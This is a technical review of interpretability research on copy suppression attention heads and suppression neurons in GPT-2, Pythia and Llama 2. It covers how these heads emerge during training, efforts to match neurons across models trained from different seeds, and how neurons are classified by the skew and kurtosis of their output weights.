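Other searches start from what heads do on artificial text. Catherine Olsson and colleagues noticed anti-induction heads in some of their larger models while looking for induction heads (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). These heads, which they called "anti-copying prefix search" heads, make the repeated token less likely instead of more likely.

McDougall and colleagues suspected that these were copy suppression heads. On a repeated string of random tokens, induction heads predict the repetition, and a copy suppression head should attend to the predicted token and lower it. To check, they gave each head two scores. The anti-induction score is how far the head directly lowers the correct next token in a repeated random string. The copy suppression score is how far it directly lowers the correct name in IOI. Among heads that scored positive on both,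 the two scores correlated strongly, and L10H7 ranked first on each.

The plot covers GPT models, Pythia models up to one labeled "Pythia-6B" (presumably the 6.9-billion-parameter model), and models that use the SoLU activation function. The claim that copy suppression exists in Pythia but is weaker is based on the Pythia heads scoring lower than L10H7. These heads show that copy suppression can form without tied embeddings or dropout, but they don't explain why it is weaker in Pythia, which also differs from GPT-2 in its training data and layer arrangement.

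Random tokens and IOI sentences are both unusual text, so the researchers also scored heads on OpenWebText, using only positions where the logit lens's top prediction had already appeared in the text. They measured how much each head suppressed that token, and added Llama 2 and a group of models with GELU activations to the comparison. Again, no head clearly suppressed the token on one kind of text and boosted it on the other, though some heads suppressed it on only one.

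The correlation makes it likely that many anti-induction heads are copy suppression heads, but neither score tests why a head attends where it does. A copy suppression head would lower the repeated token's logit because an induction head has predicted that token. A head could also match the earlier pattern directly and lower the logit of whatever token came next, without relying on a prediction. Removing the induction heads would distinguish the two, since only a copy suppression head should then stop attending to the token. McDougall and colleagues did the equivalent with the name movers in GPT-2 Small, but they report only scores for the Pythia and SoLU heads.

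Later training experiments suggest that the second kind of head can exist. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models with Pythia's configuration. They trained one normally, and for another they left out of the loss every token that completed a pair already seen in the text, about 32% of all tokens. They then examined the ten heads in each model that were best at finding the earlier occurrence of a pattern. Two of the ten in the ordinary model lowered the score of the token that had followed that occurrence, compared with six in the modified model.

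The modified loss may explain why the modified model has six of these heads and the ordinary one has two. When a word repeats, the loss counts the next token only if that token has not followed the word before, so lowering the probability of earlier continuations always helps. The modified model also has much less copying to correct. After 5,000 training steps, it completed repeated random strings correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model. Some of its six heads may therefore have learned to lower the old continuation directly rather than to correct copying. With only ten heads per model, the difference between two and six is a rough indication, and confirming this explanation would require intervening on the heads' inputs.

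### Weak heads or a weak test

Llama 2 seems to be the largest model family in which anyone has scored heads for copy suppression on ordinary text. McDougall and colleagues found such heads in both sizes they tried. The clearest were L26H28 in the 7-billion-parameter model and L30H24 in the 13-billion-parameter one. These heads had much smaller direct effects on the logits than the best heads in smaller models. The effects were smaller still on IOI, where the heads no longer divided into a group that raises the correct name's logit and a group that lowers it. The researchers think this suggests that Llama 2 solves IOI differently, perhaps without attending directly back to the name. If so, a low IOI score in Llama 2 is only weak evidence about whether a head does copy suppression.

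They also suggest that models with more heads spread the same behavior over more of them. Llama 2 13B has 1,600 heads and GPT-2 Small has 144, so a smaller effect per head needn't mean less suppression overall. Adding up the suppression from all heads in each model would be a simple check, but they don't report that total, so we can't tell whether Llama 2 suppresses copying less or just spreads the suppression over more heads.

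Some results suggest that individual heads both promote and suppress tokens. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) measured how often each head does either when models, including Mistral-7B-Instruct, answer questions with several correct answers, such as the cities in a country. Heads that promoted tokens more often also suppressed them more often, and most heads did a moderate amount of both. The published rates are averages over all the models and datasets, so a rare specialist like L10H7 would be easy to miss.

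Another reason to distrust a weak result is that the QK test assumes a predicted token appears in the residual stream as its unembedding vector. Even for L10H7, attention computed from that direction alone preserved only a quarter of the head's effect. If larger models rely more on other directions, their heads could perform all three steps of copy suppression and still score poorly on the test. Projecting a head's output onto the unembedding of the attended token has a similar weakness, since it misses the suppression of related tokens. Both tests came from work on L10H7, so it isn't surprising that L10H7 is the clearest example.

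A search can avoid these assumptions about which directions a head uses by starting from ablation. Dahiya and Blondin chose their suppressing heads in Pythia 160M, 410M and 1B by removing each head in turn and measuring the effect on IOI. But this method finds heads that help with the task, and those heads suppress the repeated name rather than the name the model is about to give.

No one seems to have published a search of every head in OPT, Gemma or Qwen for copy suppression. Nor does anyone appear to have repeated the copy-suppression-preserving ablation outside GPT-2 Small, so no other model has a figure to compare with the 76.9%. McDougall and colleagues say they lack a mechanistic understanding of the heads they found in larger models. Repeating the ablation on L26H28 would be an obvious next step, but it would have to allow for related tokens. Ordinary heads in the same model would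 also have to be tested for comparison, because many ordinary heads in GPT-2 Small scored above 50%.

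## Following suppressing heads through training at several sizes

EleutherAI saved 154 copies, called checkpoints, of each Pythia model during training. It saved one at the start, ten more by step 512, and then one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, and all sizes were trained on the same text in the same order. Researchers can use the checkpoints to test whether the same kind of head appears at the same point in training in models of different sizes, and to see what each model did before the head appeared. The theory that suppression heads form to correct naive copying predicts that the copying appears first, which can't be checked from the finished model alone.

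### When copy suppression appears

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed four tasks, including IOI, through Pythia's training. They measured performance in models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, but to save computation they looked for mechanisms only in models up to 2.8 billion. At each checkpoint they searched for a circuit, meaning the smallest set of connections between heads and MLPs that keeps at least 80% of the model's performance when the rest of the model runs on misleading input.

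Tigges and colleagues then scored the heads in each circuit for copy suppression, using the copy-suppression-preserving ablation that McDougall and colleagues designed for L10H7. The ablation therefore has results outside GPT-2 Small, but they are plotted as curves, with no percentage for any single head to compare with L10H7's 76.9%. For each model, Tigges and colleagues summed the scores of all the heads in the circuit and scaled the total across that model's checkpoints. The curves are therefore better evidence of when copy suppression appears than of how much each model has.

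Copy suppression heads appeared in roughly the same period as name movers, between about 2 and 8 billion tokens (steps 1,000 to 4,000), within the first 3% of training. How fast they appeared and how strong they became varied with model size. The models learned IOI at about the same time or slightly later, except for Pythia 70M, which never learned it. Models from 410M to 2.8B learned it fastest, while 6.9B and 12B learned it at about the same pace as 160M. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models may learn skills in order of how often the training data requires them, which would explain the shared timing. They studied only Pythia, so their results don't show whether a family trained on other data would follow the same schedule.

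To count as a copy suppression head, a head needed a score of only 10% on the preserving ablation, which many ordinary heads in GPT-2 Small would easily pass. But in the main analysis of the IOI circuit, removing the head also had to hurt performance. L10H7 would fail this condition because it suppresses the correct name, and removing it improves the IOI score.

### Different heads, same algorithm

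Individual heads in these circuits often changed roles. In Pythia 160M, L4H6 began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. L5H9, the model's main successor head, promoted the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", but it faded late in training as L11H0 took on the same behavior. Performance on the tasks held steady throughout. Tigges and colleagues give examples of such changes but no overall count, and neither of these two examples involves a suppression head.

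To find out whether the algorithm changed as well, they traced the IOI circuit backwards from the output in three stages:

- Name movers and copy suppression heads affect the two names' logits directly.
- S-inhibition heads attend to the second mention of the repeated name and steer the name movers away from it.
- Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect the repetition and pass that information to the S-inhibition heads.

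Heads of the expected kinds accounted for more than 70% of the total effect for the first stage and generally more than 50% for the other two. These shares stayed fairly level after the circuit formed in every model size from 160M to 2.8B. The clearest difference between sizes was that Pythia 160M used no duplicate-token heads.

This is good evidence that the same kinds of head perform the task throughout training. But the first stage combines name movers and copy suppression heads in one share, so a model could come to rely more on one kind and less on the other without changing that share.

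Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found similar turnover in a different task. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, they studied how Pythia 1B and ten separately trained Pythia 410M models choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". All the models were good at this by step 2,000. In the 1B model, two heads in layer 15 carried most of the information at first, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important. None of the eleven models had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training.

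Induction heads change during training too. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compares the induction heads present when the circuit formed with those in the final circuit, in three models of about 1 billion parameters. Of the heads in either set, only about a third were in both. Some of the strongest early heads had faded by the end, so tracing only the final heads backwards would miss them.

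Neurons may be even less stable than heads. *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) tracked the 5% of neurons that respond most to each of 169 pieces of Python grammar in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. For the 16 pieces that constrain the next token, the model's predictions stopped improving within the first 4% of training, but the sets of neurons for all 169 were still changing at the last checkpoint. Each set contains over 7,000 neurons, so a few specialized suppression neurons could be much more stable.

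Because of this turnover, a head's strength in a finished model depends partly on when training stopped. If one Pythia model has a strong suppression head at the last checkpoint and another has three weak ones, the difference could be temporary.

Larger models also have larger circuits. Tigges and colleagues averaged the number of heads and MLPs in each circuit over training and found that it correlated with model size, at 0.72 for IOI and between 0.6 and 0.9 across the four tasks. They conclude that more heads share the same role in larger models, which fits McDougall and colleagues' suggestion that copy suppression is spread thinly across heads in Llama 2. However, the correlation is based on at most six model sizes and uses raw counts, and larger models usually have more heads to count. Circuit membership was steadier in larger models, with fewer sudden changes than in Pythia 70M and 160M.

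### An early preference for the wrong name

Dahiya and Blondin looked more closely at early training and found that Pythia gets worse at IOI before it gets better. They counted how often the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one. In Pythia 160M, this accuracy started near 50%, fell to 31.7% at step 2,000 and later rose to almost 100%. So at step 2,000, given the prompt "Mary and John went to the store and John gave a drink to", the model usually gives "John" a higher logit than "Mary". Meanwhile, its loss on ordinary text kept falling.

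The preference for the repeated name is only relative to the correct name. At the low point, the repeated name had an average probability of 2.4% and the correct name 1.2%, and on almost 99% of prompts the model's top prediction was neither name.

To find the cause, Dahiya and Blondin looked for heads that made the answer worse at the low point. They selected 21 of the 144 heads in the 160M model, 17 of 384 at 410M and 22 of 128 at 1B. On new prompts, they replaced these heads' outputs with averages from sentences in which no name repeats. The IOI score rose by 0.80, 0.29 and 0.38, respectively.

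They also tested whether the heads were copying a name or only responding to repetition. They kept the prompt the same but changed the heads' input at the first mention of the repeated name so that it carried a different name. In the 160M model, the original name's logit fell by 2.0 and the substituted name's rose by 2.3, so the heads do copy. One of the 21 heads at this size is L4H6, which Tigges and colleagues found copying names starting at about 4 billion training tokens, close to the low point at step 2,000 (4.2 billion tokens).

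### The head that develops later

Dahiya and Blondin then replaced each head's output in the finished models with its average over prompts that used the same sentence template, and chose the head whose replacement lowered the IOI score most. They followed that head back through the checkpoints without choosing a new one at any checkpoint.

| | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
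| Selected head | L8H9 | L12H12 | L11H0 |
| Accuracy at the low point | 31.7% | 29.3% | 36.3% |
| Attention to the second mention of the repeated name, low point | 0.009 | 0.062 | 0.014 |
| The same, end of training | 0.934 | 0.336 | 0.527 |
| Projection of the head's output onto that name's unembedding, low point | −0.034 | −0.005 | −0.025 |
| The same, end of training | −6.22 | −2.10 | −7.27 |
| Change in IOI score when the head is replaced, end of training | −2.66 | −1.76 | −1.59 |
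| Share of the total improvement recovered by transplanting the head | 35% | 68% | 41% |

The selection guarantees that the head matters for IOI, so its large effect is expected. A strong name mover could also have ranked first, so the evidence for suppression is the head's strongly negative projection onto the repeated name.

At the low point, all three heads were almost inactive. In the 160M model, attention to the second mention then rose from 0.009 to 0.849 within 1,000 steps. The projection took longer to develop, reaching −1.34 at step 3,000 and −4.59 at step 5,000. The delay is clearer in the 410M model, where the head's attention was already 0.722 at step 3,000 but its projection was only −0.25. In both heads, attention developed well before the projection reached full strength. The 1B model was measured only at the low point and at the end of training.

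For the transplant, Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's final query, key, value and output weights into the model at its low point and left all the other weights alone. In the 160M model the score rose from −0.75 to 0.85. The finished model scores 3.79, so the transplant recovers

$$\frac{0.85 - (-0.75)}{3.79 - (-0.75)} \approx 35\%$$

of the improvement. Accuracy rose to 69% at 160M, 89% at 410M and 81% at 1B.

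Two controls support this result. Transplanting eight other heads chosen at random recovered between −5% and 11% of the improvement. Multiplying the immature head's output by 16 raised accuracy in the 160M model only to 36%, so that output was not just a weaker version of the mature head's. The transplant also shows that the early model already contained enough of the information the mature head uses.

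The selected head is only partly responsible for the models' accuracy. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced it in the finished models, accuracy was still 78%, 90% and 99%. A separate search of the 160M model, using a different test, found 14 heads that help by suppressing the repeated name. In the 410M model, transplanting the suppressing head together with eight heads that promote the correct name increased the recovered share from 68% to 88%.

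These results fit the theory that suppression heads form to correct copying. They show the order of events in three models, but not that copying causes suppression. Dahiya and Blondin note that the order could instead come from the training data, and that telling the two explanations apart would require changing the data or interfering with copying during training.

The method selects suppressors in the finished model and traces them back through training, so it would miss a head that suppressed names for a while and then faded. Such a head can't have been strong enough at the low point to prevent the wrong preference, but it could have contributed to the recovery.

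### Other training runs and families

The early preference for the repeated name also appeared in all nine additional 160M models that Dahiya and Blondin examined from PolyPythia, a collection of retrained Pythia models. Three had new random seeds, three had the data in a different order, and three had different starting weights. Accuracy fell below 50% in all nine, with low points between 15% and 36%. Replacing the second mention with a new name improved the score every time. They did not look for a suppressing head in these models, so these results don't show whether L8H9 has a counterpart in each.

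For GPT-2, Dahiya and Blondin used two versions of GPT-2 Small that Stanford had trained independently. At step 1,500, both models ranked the repeated name above the correct one, and replacing the head that would later matter most changed the score by only about −0.002. In the finished models, the same replacement lowered the score by 1.93 and 1.51. The heads were L10H10 in one run and L10H7 in the other. The second shares its label with the well-known head in OpenAI's GPT-2 Small only by coincidence, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Dahiya and Blondin call both heads suppressors but report no attention or projection figures for them. The heads' importance for IOI doesn't by itself rule out another role, such as moving the correct name.

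The evidence from OLMo-1B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, concerns the residual stream rather than individual heads. Early in training, when the model's accuracy was 43.7%, replacing the residual stream at the second mention with the stream from a prompt without repetition raised the score by 0.04. At the end of training, the same replacement lowered the score by 5.14. The information at that position had therefore gone from slightly harmful to important, but the experiment doesn't show which components use it.

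Early copying doesn't always lead to strong suppression. Dahiya and Blondin also trained two small eight-layer models on ordinary web text, one for 200,000 steps. Both favored the repeated name for long stretches of training, and neither developed a strong preference for the correct one.

The researchers claim the full account, in which copying comes first and suppression later, only for Pythia 160M, 410M and 1B. For the other models they claim a similar pattern of development, and they explicitly decline to infer that all of them share a circuit.

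### Lowering the wrong name or the right one

The Pythia heads improve performance by suppressing the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, whereas GPT-2 Small's L10H7 and L11H10 reduce performance by suppressing the correct name. L8H9 is therefore not a negative name mover as *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) uses the term.

The mechanisms could still be the same despite this difference, because copy suppression lowers whichever earlier token the model is about to repeat, and that can be either name. In GPT-2 Small, name movers in layers 9 and 10 favor "Mary" before the negative heads act. The selected Pythia heads sit earlier, at relative depths of 0.73, 0.52 and 0.73, compared with 0.91 for L10H7. If "John" is still a strong candidate at that point, a copy suppression head should lower it.

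Tigges and colleagues explain the Pythia heads in a similar way. They propose that the model already predicts both names strongly before the head acts, and that the head lowers the one mentioned more often. If the model predicts "John" and "Mary" equally strongly and the head attends equally to each mention, a text with two mentions of "John" and one of "Mary" gives "John" two-thirds of the attention. The head then lowers "John" twice as much as "Mary". This explanation is plausible, but they do not report how strongly the models predict each name just before the head acts.

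L8H9's attention is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of this explanation. A head that only matched the token "John" should divide its attention about equally between the two mentions, but L8H9 puts 0.934 of its attention on the second. It must be using something that distinguishes the two, such as their positions or the fact that the second is a repeat.

Like an S-inhibition head, L8H9 attends to the second mention of the name. S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small work by redirecting the name movers, whereas L8H9 directly lowers the name's logit and might also redirect name movers. Dahiya and Blondin's replacement test combines the head's direct effect with any effect through later heads, so it can't show how much each contributes.

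The evidence for the three steps of copy suppression is uneven. It is good for suppression itself, at least on IOI prompts, because the heads' outputs point away from the repeated name. But nobody has published the full OV test for these heads, which would show whether they also lower the logits of other tokens they attend to.

The evidence for earlier copying comes from the low point, when the suppressing head is barely active. Dahiya and Blondin showed that other heads copy the repeated name at that point. By the end of training, the harm from those heads had mostly disappeared, and in the 160M model they had become useful. It is unknown whether other heads still copy "John" forward when the mature L8H9 acts.

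The largest gap is that nobody has tested whether the Pythia heads attend to a token because the model is predicting it, as copy suppression heads do. The closest experiment replaced the output of the first MLP with its output on a prompt without repetition. Attention to the second mention fell by about a quarter in the 160M model and by about half in the other two. But this intervention removes information about repetition and may also change which name the model predicts, so either change could explain the drop. McDougall and colleagues' test on GPT-2 Small changed only what the name movers passed on, and repeating it on the Pythia models would help to separate the two explanations.

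Evidence from ordinary text would help too, since a head's role on one task can be misleading. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) rechecked a head in Pythia 160M that Tigges and colleagues had described as attending to the previous token. On 150 ordinary passages, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

Haklay and colleagues also list the heads in the IOI circuit that Tigges and colleagues found in Pythia 160M. In that list, L8H9 suppresses the wrong name, so the two checkpoint studies agree on what it does in this task. The list also includes L9H5, which suppresses the correct name and so matches GPT-2 Small's negative heads on IOI more closely than L8H9 does. Dahiya and Blondin's method would not have selected L9H5, because they looked for the head that helps most. If L9H5 is a copy suppression head, its attention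 to the correct name should fall when the name movers are removed.

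## Matching neurons between models trained from different seeds

There is little reason to expect suppression neurons to recur in another model family if they do not recur between models with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. Gurnee and colleagues compared such models because their neurons have the best chance of matching. The comparison covered every MLP neuron, not just suppression neurons.

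### How the matching works

Neurons, like heads, are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so Gurnee and colleagues matched them by when they activate. They ran five versions of GPT-2 Medium, which Stanford had trained from different seeds and labeled a to e, on the same 100 million tokens from the Pile, the collection Pythia was trained on. They measured how well two neurons match by the Pearson correlation between their activations across these tokens, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no linear relation.

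For each of the 98,304 neurons in model a, the study computed the correlation with every neuron in each of the other four models, in any layer, and kept the highest value per model. With so many candidates, even an unremarkable neuron will correlate with something. As a baseline, the study multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix to create artificial neurons, which are random mixtures of the real ones and carry roughly the same information as the layer. If a neuron in model a correlates much more strongly with a real neuron in another model than with any mixture, the other model represents that information in a single neuron, rather than only spreading it across a layer.

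The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is the average gap between the two:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{m \in \{b,c,d,e\}} \left( \max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{m} \right)$$

Here $\rho_{i,j}^{m}$ is the correlation with real neuron $j$ in model $m$, and $\bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{m}$ is the correlation with mixture $j$. Suppose a neuron's highest correlations in the four models are 0.82, 0.78, 0.85 and 0.75 with real neurons, and 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.15 with mixtures. The averages are 0.80 and 0.20, so the excess correlation is 0.60.

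Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they noted that no threshold is principled. A neuron with best matches of 0.9 in two models and 0.3 in the other two would score 0.40 against the same baseline and fall below the threshold. Such cases seem to be rare. Among the universal neurons in GPT-2 Medium, the best of the four matches was on average only 0.105 higher than the worst.

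The rule doesn't require one-to-one matches, so several neurons in model a can share a partner. The researchers found many near-duplicates, including 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the start of a text, so the number of universal neurons overstates the number of distinct functions the models share.

### Few neurons match

Only 1,253 neurons in GPT-2 Medium passed the threshold. Gurnee and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 Small and Pythia 160M:

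| | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | Pythia 160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | 36,864 | 98,304 | 36,864 |
| Universal neurons | 4.16% | 1.23% | 1.26% |
| Training text | OpenWebText | OpenWebText | the Pile |
| Dropout | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

(The count for GPT-2 Medium works out at 1.27%, slightly more than the percentage they give.)

The neurons that do match have unusually large weights and are off most of the time, with occasional strong activations, as one would expect of neurons that respond to one specific thing. In the first two layers, many of them respond to a particular word. In the late layers, almost all of them are prediction, suppression or partition neurons. Gurnee and colleagues identified these three types from the distribution of their output weights. A partition neuron splits the vocabulary in two, for example by raising the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowering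 the logits of those that don't.

Some suppression neurons have counterparts in models trained from other seeds, but that doesn't mean most do. Gurnee and colleagues don't report what fraction of suppression neurons pass the threshold, which we would need to know to predict whether a given neuron, such as one that suppresses years, will reappear.

### Does the share fall with size?

GPT-2 Medium has a much smaller share of universal neurons than GPT-2 Small, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the share may fall as models grow. They cite earlier work in which larger models had fewer neurons with good natural-language explanations, but they leave the question open. Their third model, Pythia 160M, has exactly as many neurons as GPT-2 Small but a share close to that of GPT-2 Medium, so size can't explain why its share is lower than GPT-2 Small's. Differences in data, dropout or architecture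 might, but their effects can't be separated with only one model for each combination.

The drop from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Medium could also come from the scoring. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that the baseline is a maximum, which may grow with model size faster than the best correlation with a real neuron does. The excess over the baseline would then shrink even if neurons matched equally well at both sizes. They propose a baseline fixed across sizes. But the number of neurons alone probably isn't the cause, because Pythia 160M and GPT-2 Medium have almost identical distributions of baseline correlations despite their different sizes.

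Comparing families gives better evidence on size than comparing seeds. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) paired models of similar size from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. Two neurons were counted as a match if each was the other's most highly correlated neuron. The number of matches grew roughly as $N^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of neurons and $\alpha$ is between 0.5 and 0.7. With $\alpha = 0.6$, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matches, so the share of its neurons that match is about 40% of the smaller model's share.

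The matches aren't an artifact of searching through more neurons. When Dravid and colleagues shuffled the text positions in one of the two models, only 20 to 100 matches remained, and that number didn't grow steadily with model size.

They explain the falling share with a model of limited capacity. A network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so it gives the most useful features a neuron of their own and mixes the rest. Let $s$ be the strength of a feature in its best neuron relative to everything else in that neuron. If two networks mix their remaining features independently, the expected correlation between their best neurons for the feature is

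$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1 + 1/s_A)(1 + 1/s_B)}}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the values in the two networks. If the feature makes up half of the variation in each neuron ($s = 1$), the correlation is 0.5. At $s = 4$ it is 0.8. Larger networks can isolate more features, but the number they isolate grows more slowly than the number of neurons. The theory assumes that features become less useful at a particular rate, and this rate determines $\alpha$, so the observed exponent is not an independent confirmation.

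These results support the suggestion that the share falls with size, but the paired models also differ in training data and architecture. The matching rule sets no minimum correlation, so the counts can't be compared with the 1% to 5% found across seeds. The total number of matches rises with size, so the falling share doesn't mean that shared suppression neurons disappear. In larger models, the matched neurons' output weights concentrate on fewer tokens, but this would fit both prediction and suppression neurons, which the measure doesn't distinguish. In Pythia, the matches occur at many depths, not mostly in late layers, with no consistent pattern across sizes.

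### When matched neurons appear and how long they last

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied the method to three checkpoints of Stanford's five GPT-2 Small models. They used 5 million tokens, a twentieth of the original amount, and scored model a against each other model separately. A neuron could therefore count as universal with respect to one model and not another, and their percentages are averages over such comparisons:

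| Checkpoint | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| Step 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| Step 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

At every threshold, the share at step 100,000 was already more than 80% of the share at step 300,000. Nandan and colleagues conclude that universal neurons emerge early, but their first checkpoint is a quarter of the way through training. In Pythia, the copy suppression heads had appeared within the first 3% of training. We can't tell from these checkpoints whether universal suppression neurons in GPT-2 formed just as early or much later. The share also depends on the threshold, and the table shows that lowering it from 0.6 to 0.4 multiplies the share by almost five.

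More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint remained universal at the next. Persistence was above 90% in layers 10 and 11, the last two, and lowest in layers 2 to 5. Nandan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that late neurons encode stable features that matter for the task, but don't test why. This may be because neurons at both ends of the network are tied to the vocabulary, which is the same in every model and never changes. A late neuron that suppresses year tokens acts on a fixed set of tokens, while a neuron in the middle reads and writes signals that other parts of the model may still be changing.

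This measure of persistence is fairly loose. A neuron still counts as universal if it correlates with some neuron in the other model, even if its partner has changed or both neurons have taken on a new role. The checkpoints are also 100,000 steps apart, so a neuron could stop matching and start again in between. Wilam found that neurons in a code model often leave a set and rejoin it, although the sets were much larger. Of the neurons that dropped out of the set responding most to a piece of Python grammar, 57% returned, typically after about 10,000 steps.

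Nandan and colleagues tested whether universal neurons matter by setting those neurons' outputs to zero, which raised the loss and substantially changed the output distribution. They report that removing all the other neurons, about 94% of the total, changed the output very little. They don't explain this result, which is hard to believe as stated because it would mean that GPT-2 Small barely needs most of its MLP neurons. Their description of the method refers to "control" neurons, and the result would be much less surprising if that group was only about as large as the universal one.

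Most of the damage came from removing the universal neurons in the first layer, with far smaller effects in every deeper layer. This makes sense because GPT-2 Small seems to identify tokens by their vectors after the first MLP, so damage there affects all later layers. The overall result therefore provides little evidence about late suppression neurons, which may recur reliably and still have only a small effect on the loss.

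### Seed studies since then

No one seems to have published excess correlations across seeds for a model larger than GPT-2 Medium. The seed studies of 2026 measure other things or use small models. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) examines attention heads in 50 trained copies of each of several models with 2, 4 or 8 layers, but in only five copies of its largest architecture, GPT-2 Small. Shi and colleagues compared four pairs of Pythia 410M runs, but they measured whether two runs place the same texts close together, which doesn't involve matching neurons.

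Yao and colleagues come closest to matching neurons across seeds, with a study of how ten Pythia 410M models choose between "is" and "are". In the Pythia 1B model they analyzed in most detail, the main pathway ends up with ten neurons that register whether the subject is plural, one head that carries this information to the verb's position, and eight later neurons that control the choice of verb. The circuits in the ten 410M models also began diffuse and generally became sparser. So the same kind of development recurs across seeds, but this doesn't show that individual neurons in one run have counterparts in another.

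A larger test could use the existing PolyPythia collection, which has ten runs at 410 million parameters, about the size of GPT-2 Medium, with checkpoints throughout training. Matching neurons across these runs would show whether Pythia's share of matched neurons falls between 160M and 410M parameters when the data and architecture stay the same.

### What activation matching misses

The correlation depends only on when neurons activate, so it can miss neurons that have the same effect but activate in different contexts. Suppose model A has one neuron that suppresses years whenever a year is plausible, while model B has four neurons with the same output weights, one each for biographies, company histories, citations and news. If each of the four covers a quarter of the cases and the neurons are rarely active, the correlation between A's neuron and any one of B's is about $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.5$.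 Subtracting the baseline puts it below the threshold. The method would find no counterpart for A's neuron, even though B suppresses years in exactly the same cases.

This kind of split is realistic. Gurnee and colleagues found groups of neurons in GPT-2 Medium that all affect the same tokens. They suggest that these neurons work as an ensemble, whose combined estimate is more reliable because each neuron makes somewhat independent errors. Two models could have equally good ensembles but divide the work differently among their neurons.

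The method can also match neurons whose effects are opposite. Neurons that suppress years are much more active when the next token is a year, presumably because a year is plausible in those contexts. A neuron that predicts years should be active in many of the same places, so a suppression neuron in one model could correlate well with a prediction neuron in another. Comparing the output weights of the neurons in each matched pair would catch such cases, but Gurnee and colleagues don't seem to report doing so.

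Different tokenizers also make matching harder, because the correlation needs both models to have an activation at the same position. If one tokenizer splits a word into two tokens and the other into three, the positions no longer line up. Gurnee and colleagues give this as a reason for staying within one family. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) compares neurons in GPT-2, Pythia 70M and TinyLlama on the 100,000 most common single words in Wikipedia. It finds that neurons with clearer interpretations are more likely to have a counterpart, though the relationship is weaker than in vision models. But a single word provides almost no context, so a neuron that responds to how likely a year is to come next would have little to respond to.

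Dravid and colleagues split ordinary text only where both tokenizers have a boundary, then average each neuron's activations within each piece. If one tokenizer splits a word as "un" and "believable" and the other as "unbel" and "ievable", the whole word becomes one piece. This allows comparisons between model families, but it blurs the activations of neurons that respond to only part of a word. The output vocabularies also still differ, so a neuron that suppresses "1984" as a single token has no exact counterpart in a model whose tokenizer splits the year into digits.

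## Surveys of output weights across families

Matching neurons by their activations requires running both models on the same text and lining up their tokens. Output weights require neither step, so a researcher can count the neurons of each type in every layer, one model at a time. Two models can have similar numbers of suppression neurons at similar depths, even if no neuron in one has a counterpart in the other. But output weights don't show when a neuron is active or, in models with gated MLPs, whether it promotes or suppresses the tokens it affects.

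### Finding suppression neurons without running the model

For each unit of activation, a neuron with output weights $w_{out}$ changes the logits by $z = W_U w_{out}$, which contains one number per token. Gurnee and colleagues classify neurons by how these numbers are distributed. If their mean over $V$ tokens is $\mu$ and their standard deviation is $\sigma$, then

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_i \left(\frac{z_i - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^3 \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_i \left(\frac{z_i - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

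Kurtosis is high when a few tokens lie far from all the others, in either direction. (A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, which some studies subtract to report "excess" kurtosis.) Skew shows the direction. Prediction and suppression neurons both have high kurtosis, but skew is positive for prediction neurons, which raise the outlying tokens, and negative for suppression neurons, which lower them.

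Suppose that the residual stream has only two numbers and the vocabulary only ten tokens: "1984", "dog" and eight other words. The unembedding row for "1984" is (1, 0). The other nine rows all start with 0, such as (0, 2) for "dog". A neuron with output weights (−3, 0) then lowers the logit of "1984" by 3 and leaves the rest alone. The mean effect is −0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.9, so "1984" lies 3 standard deviations below the mean and each of the other tokens lies a third of one above it:

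$$\text{skew} = \frac{(-3)^3 + 9 \times (1/3)^3}{10} \approx -2.7 \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{3^4 + 9 \times (1/3)^4}{10} \approx 8.1$$

The table compares this neuron with four others that have the same vocabulary.

| Effects on the ten logits | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 on one token, 0 on nine | 0.81 | −2.7 | 8.1 | Suppression |
| +3 on one token, 0 on nine | 0.81 | 2.7 | 8.1 | Prediction |
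| −3 on two tokens, 0 on eight | 1.44 | −1.5 | 3.3 | Suppression, but easy to miss |
| +1.5 on five tokens, −1.5 on five | 2.25 | 0 | 1.0 | Partition |
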